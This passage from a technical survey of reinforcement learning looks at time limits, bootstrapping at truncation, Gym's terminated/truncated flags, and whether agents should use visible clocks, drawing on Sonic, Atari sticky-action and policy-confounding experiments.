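The standard agent treats the time limit as an ending, and the step penalty makes this mistake especially misleading in this gridworld. A move that reaches the goal has a target of −1, since no further penalties follow, but the agent also gives a target of −1 to a move into a dead end at step 200. A cell where time happened to run out can therefore look as good as a cell next to the goal, and the agent may draw that sample from its buffer repeatedly. The same mistake makes values too high in this gridworld but too low in Hopper, where rewards are mostly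 positive.

### Endings as changes in the discount

Partial-episode bootstrapping does not change the discount factor, γ. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, represents every ending as a change in γ, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. In one example, a chain of three states, every step gives a reward of −1 and moving right from the third state completes the task. White has that move return the agent to the first state, rather than lead to the usual absorbing state, and sets the discount for that transition to 0. Interaction never stops, but the value of the third state excludes everything after the task is completed.

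The discount has to depend on the whole transition, not just the state it leads to. If every arrival in the first state had a discount of 0, stepping left into it from the second state would also count as finishing.

White's taxi example shows what goes wrong when the discount is 0 at a point where the task continues. A taxi has to fetch a passenger and deliver them, and turning carries an extra penalty, which doubles with the passenger on board. When the discount at pick-up is 0, the taxi minimises only its penalties up to that moment, so it ends up badly placed for the rest of the journey and its total reward is −8. When the discount is 0.1, it approaches the passenger from a better direction and gets the best possible total, −7.7. A standard agent makes the same mistake wherever the time limit falls, because it sets the discount to 0 there.

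Pardo and colleagues distinguish their method from White's in three ways: it suits tasks such as Hopper that have no natural division into episodes, it keeps γ constant, and the agent never experiences a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. The third difference is the important one. If a reset at the time limit were an ordinary transition, giving it a discount of 0 would reproduce the standard agent's error, while a discount of 0.99 would make the agent value the new starting state instead of the one it was in. Partial-episode bootstrapping ignores the reset and uses the last state the agent reached before it.

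### From one flag to two

For years, the most common software interface made this mistake easy. In OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, each step returned a single "done" flag, which meant only that the simulator needed a reset. A separate entry in the additional information recorded whether a time limit was the cause. The Farama Foundation found that many implementations overlooked that entry and treated every ending as a termination. Gym also applied time limits by default, so users could make the mistake without choosing a limit.

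In code, the error comes down to one word. The Farama Foundation's tutorial gives the incorrect and correct targets as

$$y = r + \gamma(1 - \text{done})V(s')$$

$$y = r + \gamma(1 - \text{terminated})V(s')$$

The foundation blamed missing documentation. On 21 July 2022, it checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (a DQN, or deep Q-network, is a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network). Only the tutorial for Google's TensorFlow Agents library handled the two endings correctly. Google had noticed the problem and designed an interface that returns a discount factor instead of "done", which is close to White's approach.

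Gym version 0.26 replaced the single "done" flag with two, "terminated" and "truncated", and Gymnasium kept them. The change deliberately broke existing code. The Farama Foundation had considered a richer "done" flag that would still work as a true-or-false value, and also returning a discount factor, as Google does. With either option, old code could have kept running with the mistake in it, and nothing would have prompted users to fix it. The foundation also objected that a discount factor belongs to the learning method, whereas Gym describes only the environment.

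By 2026, the distinction was well established. *Jaxnasium* returns separate flags for the two cases, as does Gymnax, an earlier library of the same type, which according to *Jaxnasium* has done so since version 1.0. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits as standard practice for algorithms that reuse old experience. But according to *rl-triton*, the fast training library PufferLib still exposes one flag per step and offers no way to supply a value for an interrupted episode.

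Even with separate flags for termination and truncation, the designer must still decide what the time limit means. At a time limit, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) keeps the estimated future value only if the cut-off is there just to limit data collection. Bootstrapping at the end of every episode would also be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls bootstrapping past true endings the most common bug in computing returns, one that teaches the agent "fake continuation values".

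The textbook also includes a short program to catch that bug. It takes a single "done" flag and checks that the target equals the immediate reward whenever the flag is set. If a user also sets the flag for time limits, the standard agent's incorrect target passes the check and the correct target fails.

### Keeping the estimate up to date

Even with the right flags, an algorithm can use an outdated value for the last state. Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, encountered this problem while training simulated walking robots with soft actor-critic (SAC), which learns from stored experience and gives the agent a bonus for keeping its actions varied. SAC had consistently performed worse than PPO in simulations that run thousands of robots in parallel, and the researchers identified incorrect handling of time limits as one of three causes.

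PPO can estimate the value of the interrupted state once, when the episode stops, because it uses the data immediately and then discards them. SAC may draw the same transition from its buffer many updates later, after both the value function and the policy have changed. The policy change matters because SAC values a state by sampling an action from the current policy, and a value computed when the transition was collected reflects an action from an older policy.

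Sabatini and colleagues therefore store the observation from before the reset, along with a marker for time limits, and recompute its value each time the algorithm draws the transition. A value computed when the episode stopped could be thousands of updates old by then. With 8,192 robots taking 24 steps per round of training, their buffer of five million transitions holds about 25 rounds of experience, and the algorithm makes 200 batches of updates in every round.

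Across seven robot models, the revised SAC matched PPO's rewards on four-legged robots and exceeded them on humanoids. The revision also narrowed the range of actions, started training with less random movement, and used rewards from several steps in each target, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the time-limit correction. SAC still took considerably longer to train than PPO.

### When the value at the cut-off is a guess

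A more basic difficulty is that the agent may have no good estimate for the last state. Suppose a robot always starts on the same line and can see how far it has travelled. The furthest positions it reaches appear only at the end of episodes, so the agent never learns what follows them. Their values are whatever the table or neural network supplies. With γ = 0.99, an error of 50 points there becomes an error of 49.5 points one step earlier and, after enough updates, about 18 points a hundred steps earlier.

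Agents without a clock cope well with a real deadline in this case, but it is awkward for partial-episode bootstrapping, which requires the agent to encounter its last states again with time left in the episode.

Pardo and colleagues accept that the method depends on reliable predictions, and they recommend randomising the starting states so that a state reached at the limit in one episode can occur early in another. They also see a use for ending episodes early on purpose. A designer who starts training near the goal and gradually moves the starting point further away could stop an episode as soon as the agent reaches familiar states and use the value it has already learned there.

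Treating the limit as a true ending is also a guess, because it assumes the last state is worth zero. For the steady hopper, that is wrong by 200 points. Whether the agent's own estimate is closer to the true value than zero is depends on how much of the task the agent has explored.

Wang, Bowden and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation*, wanted to estimate how close a robot arm is to completing a task using only recorded episodes and a label for success or time-out. A time-out may mean the robot had failed for good, or that it had dropped an object and was about to pick it up again. Counting every time-out as a failure therefore makes the policy look worse than it is, which is called truncation bias.

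Their method works in two stages. It first values only the states that led to a recorded success, on a scale from −1 at the goal to 1 for no prospect of reaching it. A state k steps before the goal gets 1 − 2γᵏ. The second stage covers all the episodes. If a timed-out episode passed through a state similar to one from a successful episode, that state takes the lower, more favorable value, and so do the states leading up to it. Episodes with no such overlap still count as failures, so a timed-out episode gets credit only from a success observed elsewhere in the data.

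The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm moving a bowl (with a limit of 250 steps), a simulated arm fitting a square nut onto a peg (200 steps), and a real arm that a human operator used to fold cloth (300 steps). One measure was how often the method correctly predicted, in the steps leading up to a success, that the robot would finish in time. On this measure, it scored best on all three tasks and more than doubled the next-best score on cloth folding.

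It also had the weakest scores for recognising states in timed-out episodes as unpromising, though Wang and colleagues describe the loss as small. The value estimates depend on which states the neural network represents as similar, so a hopeless attempt sometimes gets the value of a successful one that looked like it. The researchers list this as a limitation. They think the second stage helped less on the peg task because the policy couldn't recover from a dropped nut and because successful attempts often looked the same as unsuccessful ones until something went wrong. Their measures can't be used to tell which timed-out attempts would have succeeded with more time, since nobody observed what came next.

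Designers who use a simulator can find out what rewards follow the time limit by running it past that point. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* does this when training a value network before the main training begins, extending each episode until the bound given earlier, r_max γⁿ/(1 − γ), falls to the largest error the designer will accept. Across 15 simulated robot tasks, the extension reduced the total number of simulated steps needed to reach a target score by 10.4%, even counting the extra steps in the longer episodes. The comparison was with returns that stopped at the limit, so it doesn't show whether extending episodes works better than bootstrapping.

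Longer episodes replace the guess with observed rewards, but the number of extra steps needed rises steeply with γ. For a tolerance of 1 point, the steady hopper needs 528 extra steps at γ = 0.99 and 7,598 at γ = 0.999. Even 528 extra steps would make a 50-step episode more than eleven times as long, and the designer would lose much of the benefit of frequent resets.

### Scores that stop at the limit

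Benchmarks often add up the rewards an agent collects before the time limit. A bootstrapping agent doesn't optimise that total, so it can score badly while doing what its designer intended. In the gridworld, suppose both agents start two moves from the small goal and six from the large one, with a limit of three steps. The time-aware agent reaches the small goal and scores 20 − 2 = 18. The bootstrapping agent heads for the large goal, runs out of time and scores −3. Without the limit, it would have scored 50 − 6 = 44.

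If the three steps are a real deadline, the low score is fair and the designer has used the wrong method. If they are only a training device, the evaluation should last longer, as it did for the Cube Pusher. A benchmark that uses the same limit for training and scoring doesn't specify which kind of limit it is, and it favours agents that treat the limit as a deadline.

In the workshop version of their paper, Pardo and colleagues propose a different correction. They argue that researchers should report the discounted return instead of the plain sum of rewards, because agents learn to maximise the discounted return. They scored Hopper and Walker2d this way, but the measure barely reflects how long a robot stays up. With γ = 0.99, a steady hopper that falls at step 1,000 loses less than 0.01 points out of 200 compared with one that never falls. The gap between 7,238 steps and a million has almost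 no effect on the discounted return, and the researchers found it only because they also counted how long the robots stayed up.

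## The view that a visible clock is a shortcut and should be removed

The third view is that agents wrongly rely on a visible clock, a spurious cue that predicts reward in training without affecting it. This would be the same mistake as memorising a level of a platform game and jumping 12 seconds in because that is when the pit arrives. The habit fails in a new level, where the pit is somewhere else.

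### Sonic without its scoreboard

The main evidence comes from the Sonic experiments of Song and colleagues, which used a benchmark from Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018). *Gotta Learn Fast* divides levels from three Sonic games into 47 for training and 11 for testing. The test levels mostly reuse the objects and textures of the training levels in new layouts. The agent sees the screen, chooses buttons about 15 times a second and earns reward for moving right. An episode ends when the character finishes the level, loses a life or has played for 4,500 steps, about five minutes.

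Song and colleagues trained agents until they earned a reward of 5,000 on the training levels, then measured their reward from a range of starting positions in the test levels. They also made saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the top-left corner, along with clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character runs forwards.

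The researchers then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard. It couldn't see the character, the enemies or the ground, yet it still reached a training reward of 5,000. A high training reward therefore doesn't show that an agent has learned to look at the game.

In a further experiment, they covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training and left the rest of the screen visible. Average reward on the test levels rose for both of the image-processing networks they tried:

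| Network | Scoreboard visible | Scoreboard hidden | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| NatureCNN | 1,052 | 1,141 | +8.5% |
| IMPALA | 1,130 | 1,250 | +10.6% |

The gains are about two and three times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 40. Each figure is an average over runs, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance. But they are small compared with the drop from 5,000 in training to little more than 1,000 in testing. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because less reward is available in an episode that starts partway through a level. Even so, most of the agents' trouble with new levels probably had other causes.

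### Why knowing the time can be enough

Suppose a game always starts in the same state s₀ and contains no randomness, and the agent's policy π always picks the same action in the same state. Then

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t, \pi(s_t))$$

where F stands for the rules of the game. The starting state fixes the first action, which fixes the second state, and so on, so the step count t alone determines where the agent is. The link holds only while the agent keeps to the same policy, which makes it a case of policy confounding. A designer could write down the actions in order and replay them without looking at the screen. Such a list is an open-loop policy, and it earns exactly the same reward as π. Training gives the agent no reason to prefer the policy that looks.

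*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examines this problem in the most widely used collection of Atari games. The original console had no source of randomness, and the software always starts a game in the same state. To show how an algorithm can exploit this, the paper tests the Brute, which stores every history of actions and images it has experienced, follows the best one found so far and occasionally tries a random action. In a deterministic game the actions determine the images, so the Brute is in effect memorising a sequence of button presses. In an earlier evaluation, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

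Machado and colleagues propose sticky actions as a remedy. At every frame, the game repeats the previous action instead of taking the agent's new one with probability ς. The chance of a delay of exactly k frames is ςᵏ(1 − ς). (Their paper prints this formula with ς and 1 − ς swapped, which contradicts its own definition.) With ς = 0.25, the value they use, a change of action takes effect immediately 75% of the time. A memorised sequence with 20 changes of action therefore runs exactly as planned in only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of episodes.

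They trained the Brute and DQN for 50 million frames, with and without sticky actions, and averaged the scores of the last 100 episodes:

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
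| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute scores about the same in Space Invaders and Seaquest as an agent that presses buttons at random, whose scores *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists as 148 and 68. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially affected only the Brute. That fits DQN's results but slightly understates the effect on a third algorithm, Sarsa(λ), which estimates values from hand-designed image features. It lost 18% of its score in Asterix and 19% in Space Invaders. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework that turns sticky actions on by default, also reports that they usually lower scores, though Rainbow, a stronger version of DQN, still outscored the original.

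A gentler alternative is to randomise the start of the game, either by adding a random number of idle steps or by starting from a position that a human player reached. Machado and colleagues object that everything after the start remains deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well, and that the idle steps have no effect in Freeway. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones adds randomness throughout the game, but it can ruin a good policy in games such as Q*bert, where one wrong move sends the player off a pyramid. With sticky actions, the agent can cancel a move before reaching the edge.

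Sticky actions leave a clock visible but make it a less reliable guide to the state, so the agent gains more from looking at the game.

The Sonic benchmark already made the timing of actions slightly random. Each action lasts four frames, and one in four starts a frame late. This didn't end open-loop play. Nichol and colleagues tested a script called JERK, which ignores the screen, tracks the average reward of each button sequence it has tried and replays the best ones more and more often. The benchmark gives an algorithm a million steps on each test level and averages the reward over all the episodes it plays. JERK scored 1,904 points, compared with 1,489 for PPO trained from scratch and 7,438 for human players.

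A one-frame delay lasts a sixtieth of a second and rarely matters when a character mostly has to run right. The Brute's performance may also collapse partly because it treats every new history of images as a new state, so a single delay can leave it with no stored experience to use, whereas JERK continues its sequence. The Atari results therefore show that sticky actions defeat the Brute, but other policies that ignore the screen may still work.

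### Features that change from level to level

Song and colleagues describe the general problem by splitting what the agent sees into two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h(f(s), g_\theta(s))$$

Here, s is the state and θ identifies the level. The function f produces features that mean the same thing in every level, such as the character, monsters and items. The function g produces features that depend on the level, such as backgrounds and textures, and h combines both sets of features into one image. A policy that relies on the features from f should work in new levels, while one that relies on the features from g may fail.

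They demonstrate this with a simple linear control problem in which the agent in effect sees the state twice, once through a function f that is the same in every level and once through a function g that scrambles the state differently in each level. With only one training level, a policy can use f and g in any proportion and still perform perfectly, but only a policy that relies entirely on f also works in a new level. For a one-step version of the problem, they proved that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't fully remove the reliance on g, so some loss on new levels is unavoidable. In experiments with the longer problem, the loss grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs, so four times as many inputs roughly doubled it.

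They also trained networks that received only the output of g, much like the Sonic agent that received only the scoreboard. On the linear problem, NatureCNN could memorise 30 levels but not 50, and IMPALA could memorise two but not five. A larger version of IMPALA couldn't memorise even two. How much an agent can memorise from uninformative observations depends on its network, and a larger network doesn't necessarily memorise more.

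A timer does not fit this scheme well. A reading of 0:30 looks the same in every Sonic level, so by appearance it belongs with the shared features, but the character's position at 0:30 and the right action there vary between levels. In the linear experiments, the scenery changes and the underlying task stays the same. Those experiments support the broad claim that agents rely on irrelevant features, but they provide less evidence about clocks.

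### What a saliency map can establish

The saliency maps in the Sonic study follow a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The researcher blurs a small patch of the image I to get an altered image I′, runs both through the network and computes

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

where π(I) stands for the network's raw scores for the available actions. A large S means that blurring the patch changed those scores a lot. Repeating this across the image gives a heat map.

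Greydanus and colleagues tested the saliency method on agents that had been made to overfit. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each Atari frame to encode an expert agent's most likely action, then trained agents to predict the expert's choices. Control agents saw random hints. After three million frames, both groups scored at or above human baselines, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference because the overfit agents focused on the hints.

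They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout and asked which had the more robust strategy. From the videos alone, 48% chose the overfit agent and 35% the control. With saliency maps added, 26% chose the overfit agent and 58% the control. The experiment is strong evidence that good play can conceal a bad cue. It is an easy test of saliency maps, though, because the researchers planted the cue themselves and it directly revealed the right action, whereas a timer is only indirectly related to it.

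Saliency maps are much harder to interpret when nobody knows in advance what the agent relies on. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three had further experimental support. One of the 46 concerned a clock cue, with researchers inferring that an agent in a racing game read the time of day from the background colour and was preparing for the next race.

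Atrey and colleagues then ran a test similar to altering a clock. In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. The game is deterministic and the score rises during play, so one of their hypotheses was that the agent had learned a lookup table from scores to actions. They changed the displayed score in four ways: freezing it, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero at intervals, and replacing it with random numbers.

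The changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, usually because it died earlier, and the irregular changes clearly hurt its performance. The saliency of the score hardly changed. Across the four interventions, the change in reward had a correlation of 0.04 to 0.27 with the change in saliency, so the map by itself gave almost no indication of how much the display mattered. The drop in reward is evidence that the display influenced the agent's actions, although a strange number on the screen might disturb a network that made little use of the score before.

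For Sonic, the highlighted timer is therefore only a reason to suspect that the agent relies on the clock. The black rectangle is better evidence because it changed what the agent could see, and the researchers measured the result.

### What the black rectangle covered

The rectangle hid the score and the player's ring count as well as the time, since Sonic's on-screen display shows all three. Song and colleagues call the hidden area the scoreboard in one version of their paper and the timer in the published version. In their slides, they describe the agent trained on the scoreboard alone as having seen only the timer.

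The time alone may not have been enough for that agent. The timer counts whole seconds, so it shows the same reading for about 15 decisions in a row. It also starts from the same reading in all 47 training levels, so an agent that saw only the timer would have to play them all the same way. The score and ring count change with events in the level, so they could help the agent work out which level it is in and how far it has got. The gain from masking might come from hiding any of the three numbers.

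The timer has some relevance to Sonic's reward. Nichol and colleagues award up to 9,000 points for distance and a bonus for finishing, which starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero at 4,500 steps, so the time helps to predict the bonus. But each step of delay reduces the bonus by the same 0.22 points, so the agent has a reason to hurry but almost none to check the clock. Discounting weakens the bonus's influence further, as Nichol and colleagues note. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1,000 points that is 500 steps away has a discounted value of less than 7. Song and colleagues mention only horizontal progress when describing the reward, so their experiment may not have used the bonus.

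The 4,500-step limit gives the agent a better reason to use the timer. Like the driver in Queue of Cars, the agent should take more risks when little time is left. Masking the timer prevents this legitimate use as well as the shortcut. In the Sonic tests, the benefit of masking evidently outweighed whatever the agents lost.

### When hiding a display costs reward

A learned reward function can rely on the same kind of shortcut. When designers can't write down a reward function, they may train a network to predict reward and use its output to train the agent. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained such networks to predict the true rewards in Atari games. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the network relied most consistently on the score display. The score changes on the same step as the reward, so the network could predict reward just by detecting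 a change in the digits. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the network used the ball instead.

When the researchers removed the score from the screen, the Seaquest network's predictions became much noisier, while the Breakout network's were unaffected. They recommend removing score displays when testing methods that learn rewards, because most real tasks don't display the reward.

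Their results also suggest that hiding a display can lower agents' scores. PPO agents trained for ten million steps on Seaquest's true reward earned 1,746 with the score visible and 934 without it. With the learned reward, they earned 712 and 540. Even in Breakout, hiding the score reduced the results of agents trained on the true reward from 360 to 259. Michaud and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so the size of the loss is uncertain. A loss would make sense, though, because these agents trained and played on the same game, where a shortcut keeps working. The benefit Song and colleagues saw was on levels their agents had never played.

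A designer who doesn't know which part of the screen to hide might try to automate the choice. *MaDi* (2023) trains a network to dim distracting parts of the image, and on one robot task the network produced useful masks within 20,000 steps. *MaDi* tested it on distractions such as video backgrounds, which don't help predict reward. Because the network learns from reward, it might well leave a timer visible if the timer does help predict reward.

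*Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* instead uses recordings of human play to select regions of the screen. On six Atari games, agents that saw an average of only 16% of the screen scored 1.10 times as much as agents that saw everything, a difference that was not statistically significant. Agents that saw the opposite regions scored 0.68 times as much as those that saw everything, so agents could still learn a lot from the parts of the screen that people seemed not to need. Training and testing used the same games, so the results don't show whether the masks help in new ones.

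Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, randomly swap neighbouring features inside the network during training and leave the image intact. This makes it harder for the agent to tie a reward to one exact spot on the screen. They report better results than competing methods on unseen levels of procedurally generated games. They designed the technique for misleading visual features in general, not specifically for clocks.

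### The missing test of the timer

No published experiment appears to hide or alter only an on-screen timer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents trained on the original Atari games on altered versions. The alterations mainly simplify the game or change its colours, so a lower score could have many causes. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) tests AI models on games that are paused, run at normal speed or run up to twice as fast. The displayed time changes with the pace of the game, so the effect of the display alone remains unknown.

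A cleaner experiment on Sonic would take little work. Researchers could cover only the timer in one group of agents, only the score and rings in another, and an equally large patch of sky in a third. They could also take a trained agent and set its timer ten seconds ahead without changing anything else. If the agent jumped ten seconds early, the timer would be triggering the jump. The test mode in SB3 Contrib's wrapper, which holds the time input at zero, already allows a similar check for agents that receive the time as a number.

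Covering the timer would still leave the clouds and textures that the saliency maps also highlighted. In a later talk, *Generalization Mysteries in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues ask why agents overfit even in gridworlds, which have no rich scenery to mislead them. One possibility they raise is that the agent has come to expect certain events at certain times, which it could do without a clock on the screen.

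## When time is a legitimate cue and when it stands in for something else

Two questions about a task settle whether an agent should act on a clock:

1. If the time changed and everything else in the world stayed the same, would the best action change?
2. Will that still be true where people use the agent?

If the best action depends on the time both during training and afterward, the agent needs to know the time. If it depends on the time only during training, the agent learns habits from the clock that won't apply later. If the best action never depends on the time, the clock can help predict it only because it correlates with something else, and the agent should observe that instead.

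| Case | Does the best action depend on the time? | Does it still do so in use? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Moment, used with the same deadline | Yes. The agent should stay with five steps left and jump with one left | Yes | Show the remaining time |
| Hopper, trained in 300-step episodes but meant to hop indefinitely | Yes, near step 300, where the "photo finish" gains distance | No | Bootstrap past the limit, without a clock |
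| A platform game in which the agent usually reaches a pit after 12 seconds | No. The agent should jump when it gets to the pit | No | Hide the clock or break its link with position |

Each of the three views suits one of these cases.

A designer who knows the rules of the task can determine precisely when time is a legitimate cue. In *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Allen (2025) prove that if the rewards, rules and discount factors are the same at every step, and every discount factor is below 1, then the best possible value of a state is also the same at every step, and a policy that is best at one step can serve for all of them. Time can therefore matter only if the rewards, rules or discount factors change with it. A shop that closes at six changes the rewards, and a bridge that lifts on a schedule changes the rules.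 A fixed time limit changes the discount factor, which Chen and Allen set to zero at the horizon, much as White does for other endings.

### Endings that make a clock useless

Not every ending gives the agent a reason to watch the time. Suppose that each step ends the episode with the same probability h, however long the episode has lasted, and that this is part of the task. After a step that earns r and leads to state s′, the target is r if the episode ends and r + γv(s′) if it continues. The average is

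$$h\,r + (1-h)\,[\,r + \gamma v(s')\,] = r + \gamma(1-h)\,v(s')$$

This target does not depend on t, so a clock adds no information about it. The risk of ending acts as extra discounting. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.001, the effective discount factor is 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901, and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to about 91.

Episodes with this risk last 1,000 steps on average, but an episode that has already lasted 900 steps will last another 1,000 on average. The steady hopper, which earns 2 points a step, is therefore worth about 182 points at every step. Under a fixed limit, its value falls as the end approaches, because the chance of ending is zero until the last step and one at that step.

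Discounting can be read the same way. Ribera Borrell, Richter and Schütte (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons*, restate a result they trace to Derman in 1970: an endless task with discount factor γ has the same expected return as an undiscounted task that ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. An agent with γ = 0.99 plans as though every step had a 1% chance of being its last. The two tasks match only in expected return, so learning may still differ between them.

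In Last Moment, with h = 0.2 and no discounting, episodes last five steps on average. At every step, a jump earns 1 point and then loses 4 on average, for a total of −3, so the agent should never jump. If h were above 0.5, it should jump at once. Counting steps would not help the agent in either case.

It might seem that any random limit would have this effect, but Mandal, Radanović and colleagues (2023), in *Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths*, show why it doesn't. If H is the length of the episode, the agent should discount the value of the next state at step k by

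$$\frac{P(H \ge k+1)}{P(H \ge k)}$$

which is the chance that an episode that has reached step k will continue. This ratio is the same at every step only in the memoryless case.

Suppose Last Moment is equally likely to last 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 steps. At step 3, jumping earns 0 on average, while waiting is worth a third of a point. At step 5, jumping always earns 1. An agent that sees the elapsed time should wait until step 4 or 5 to jump. Either choice earns an average of 0.2 points per episode. An agent without a clock can do no better than never jumping, which earns 0.

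Elapsed time can also be a sign that the end is further away. Mandal and colleagues have in mind settings such as visits to an online platform. One family of episode-length distributions they study has many short episodes and a few very long ones. If the chance of reaching step k is 1/k², an episode has a 25% chance of continuing past its first step, 83% past its tenth and 98% past its hundredth. A recommendation system should therefore plan further ahead for a user who has already stayed a long time, even though the visit has no deadline.

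### How a policy creates a false cue

In the platform game, the clock predicts the right action although the right action doesn't depend on it. In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) explain how the agent's own policy produces this kind of link, which they named policy confounding. Their main example is the Frozen T-Maze, where the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the far end. It doesn't see the signal again but can remember it, and it always sees its location. The right goal earns 1 point, the wrong one loses 1, and each step loses 0.1.

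The variables an agent keeps form a Markov representation if they are enough to predict the reward and their own next values, in every state and for every action. In the maze, the original signal and the current location are enough, and the agent needs both.

A weaker condition requires the predictions to hold only in the states that one particular policy π visits, for the actions it takes there. Suau and colleagues call a representation that meets this condition π-Markov. If a trained agent always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, the signal can be inferred from its location. The location alone then predicts everything that happens, and the agent can forget the signal after its first move.

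To separate the two conditions, the researchers borrow the do-operator from the study of causation. It marks the difference between observing that a variable has some value and setting it to that value. Write Φ(s) for the variables the agent keeps. The policy confounds this representation if, for some state and action,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \neq R^\pi(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

or if the same comparison fails for predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward in states that the agent reaches by following its policy. The right side is the reward if someone puts the agent there, whatever the values of the variables it ignores. An agent that walks to the green goal under its usual policy always earns 1, because it goes there only after a green signal. An agent that someone places at the green goal may earn 1 or lose 1.

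Suau and colleagues prove that if following a particular policy lets an agent drop a variable it would otherwise need, the policy has confounded the representation. They also show that an agent may pick up a variable irrelevant to the task, and they give time as an example.

### Watch the Time

Their example, inspired by the Sonic experiments, is a grid called Watch the Time. The agent walks from a fixed start cell to a goal worth 1 point and loses 0.1 for each pink cell it steps on. It sees its location and the number of steps taken. If it moves at random, only its location helps to predict the next reward. If it follows the best route, it is always in the same cell at the same step, so the step count perfectly predicts the rewards and the next state. The agent can then choose every move from the step count alone and still earn the maximum.

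Suppose something pushes the agent back one cell on a straight stretch. An agent that goes by its location walks that cell again, but one that goes by the step count carries on with its list of moves, makes the next turn one cell too early and may walk through the pink cells. Applying the first question correctly shows that time is not a legitimate cue here, because the best move in any given cell is the same at step 3 as at step 8.

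Suau and colleagues did not train an agent on this grid. The example proves that a policy based on time alone can be optimal and fragile, but it does not prove that a learning algorithm would find that policy when the agent can also observe its location.

Pardo and colleagues also noticed that time can stand in for the state, and saw this as an advantage because a policy that ignores the state can be easier to learn. Such a policy is reasonable for a machine that repeats one movement under identical conditions, but after one unexpected push, the time no longer indicates the machine's state.

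### Three grids in which agents lose track

Suau and colleagues trained agents on three other grids. In each, they let the agent settle into a route and then tested it in an altered version of the grid that forced it off that route.

| Grid | What the agent comes to rely on | What it comes to ignore | Change in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | Its location | The signal it saw at the start | Ice makes it slip from one path to the other |
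| Key2Door, a corridor with a key near the start and a door at the end | Its location | Whether it has been to the key | It starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion, a grid in which the usual route stays in the top row | Its column | Its row | A sign forces it into the bottom row |

In the first two grids, location stands in for memory, and in the third, one coordinate stands in for the full position. The experiments support the theory behind Watch the Time, but they provide no direct evidence about clock cues because none of the grids contains a clock.

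Suau and colleagues compared PPO and DQN over ten random seeds. On all three grids, PPO's return in the altered version rose at first, then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN kept performing optimally in both versions long after its policy had settled. They attribute the difference to the data each algorithm learns from. PPO uses only data from its current policy, while DQN's buffer of 100,000 moves still contained a variety of routes. When they reduced the buffer to the latest 10,000 moves, DQN's return in the altered version fell too.

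They also looked for the cause inside the Frozen T-Maze policy. They swapped the remembered signal from green to purple, left the rest of the agent's input alone and measured how much its action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps of training, the swap changed them a lot near the end of the upper path. By 100,000 steps, it affected them only at the start, so the agent had learned to use the signal near the end of the path and later stopped using it there.

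Random actions helped in some cases. With the small buffer, DQN coped with the ice when it continued to choose one action in ten at random. PPO's return on the ice no longer declined when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Added randomness also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

A later study of a similar corridor suggests why. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) calculates how often an agent at the door end has the key. The figure is 83% even if the agent moves completely at random, because it starts close to the key, and 99.9% if it picks the right move nine times in ten. With two possible moves, an agent that otherwise always moves correctly will still do so nine times in ten when 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones. It would therefore almost never be at the door end without the key, which is the case that shows why the key matters.

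The same study attributes much of PPO's failure to how it handles advantages, its measure of how well each action turned out. For an agent that ignores the key and usually moves well, going to the door with the key is common and has an advantage of 0.006, while going there without it is rare and has an advantage of −0.994. The mistake therefore counts more than a hundred times as much, which pushes the agent to notice the key. Most versions of PPO rescale the advantages within each batch of data, and Suau argues that this removes the correction. Without rescaling, PPO performed well in the altered versions of all three grids.

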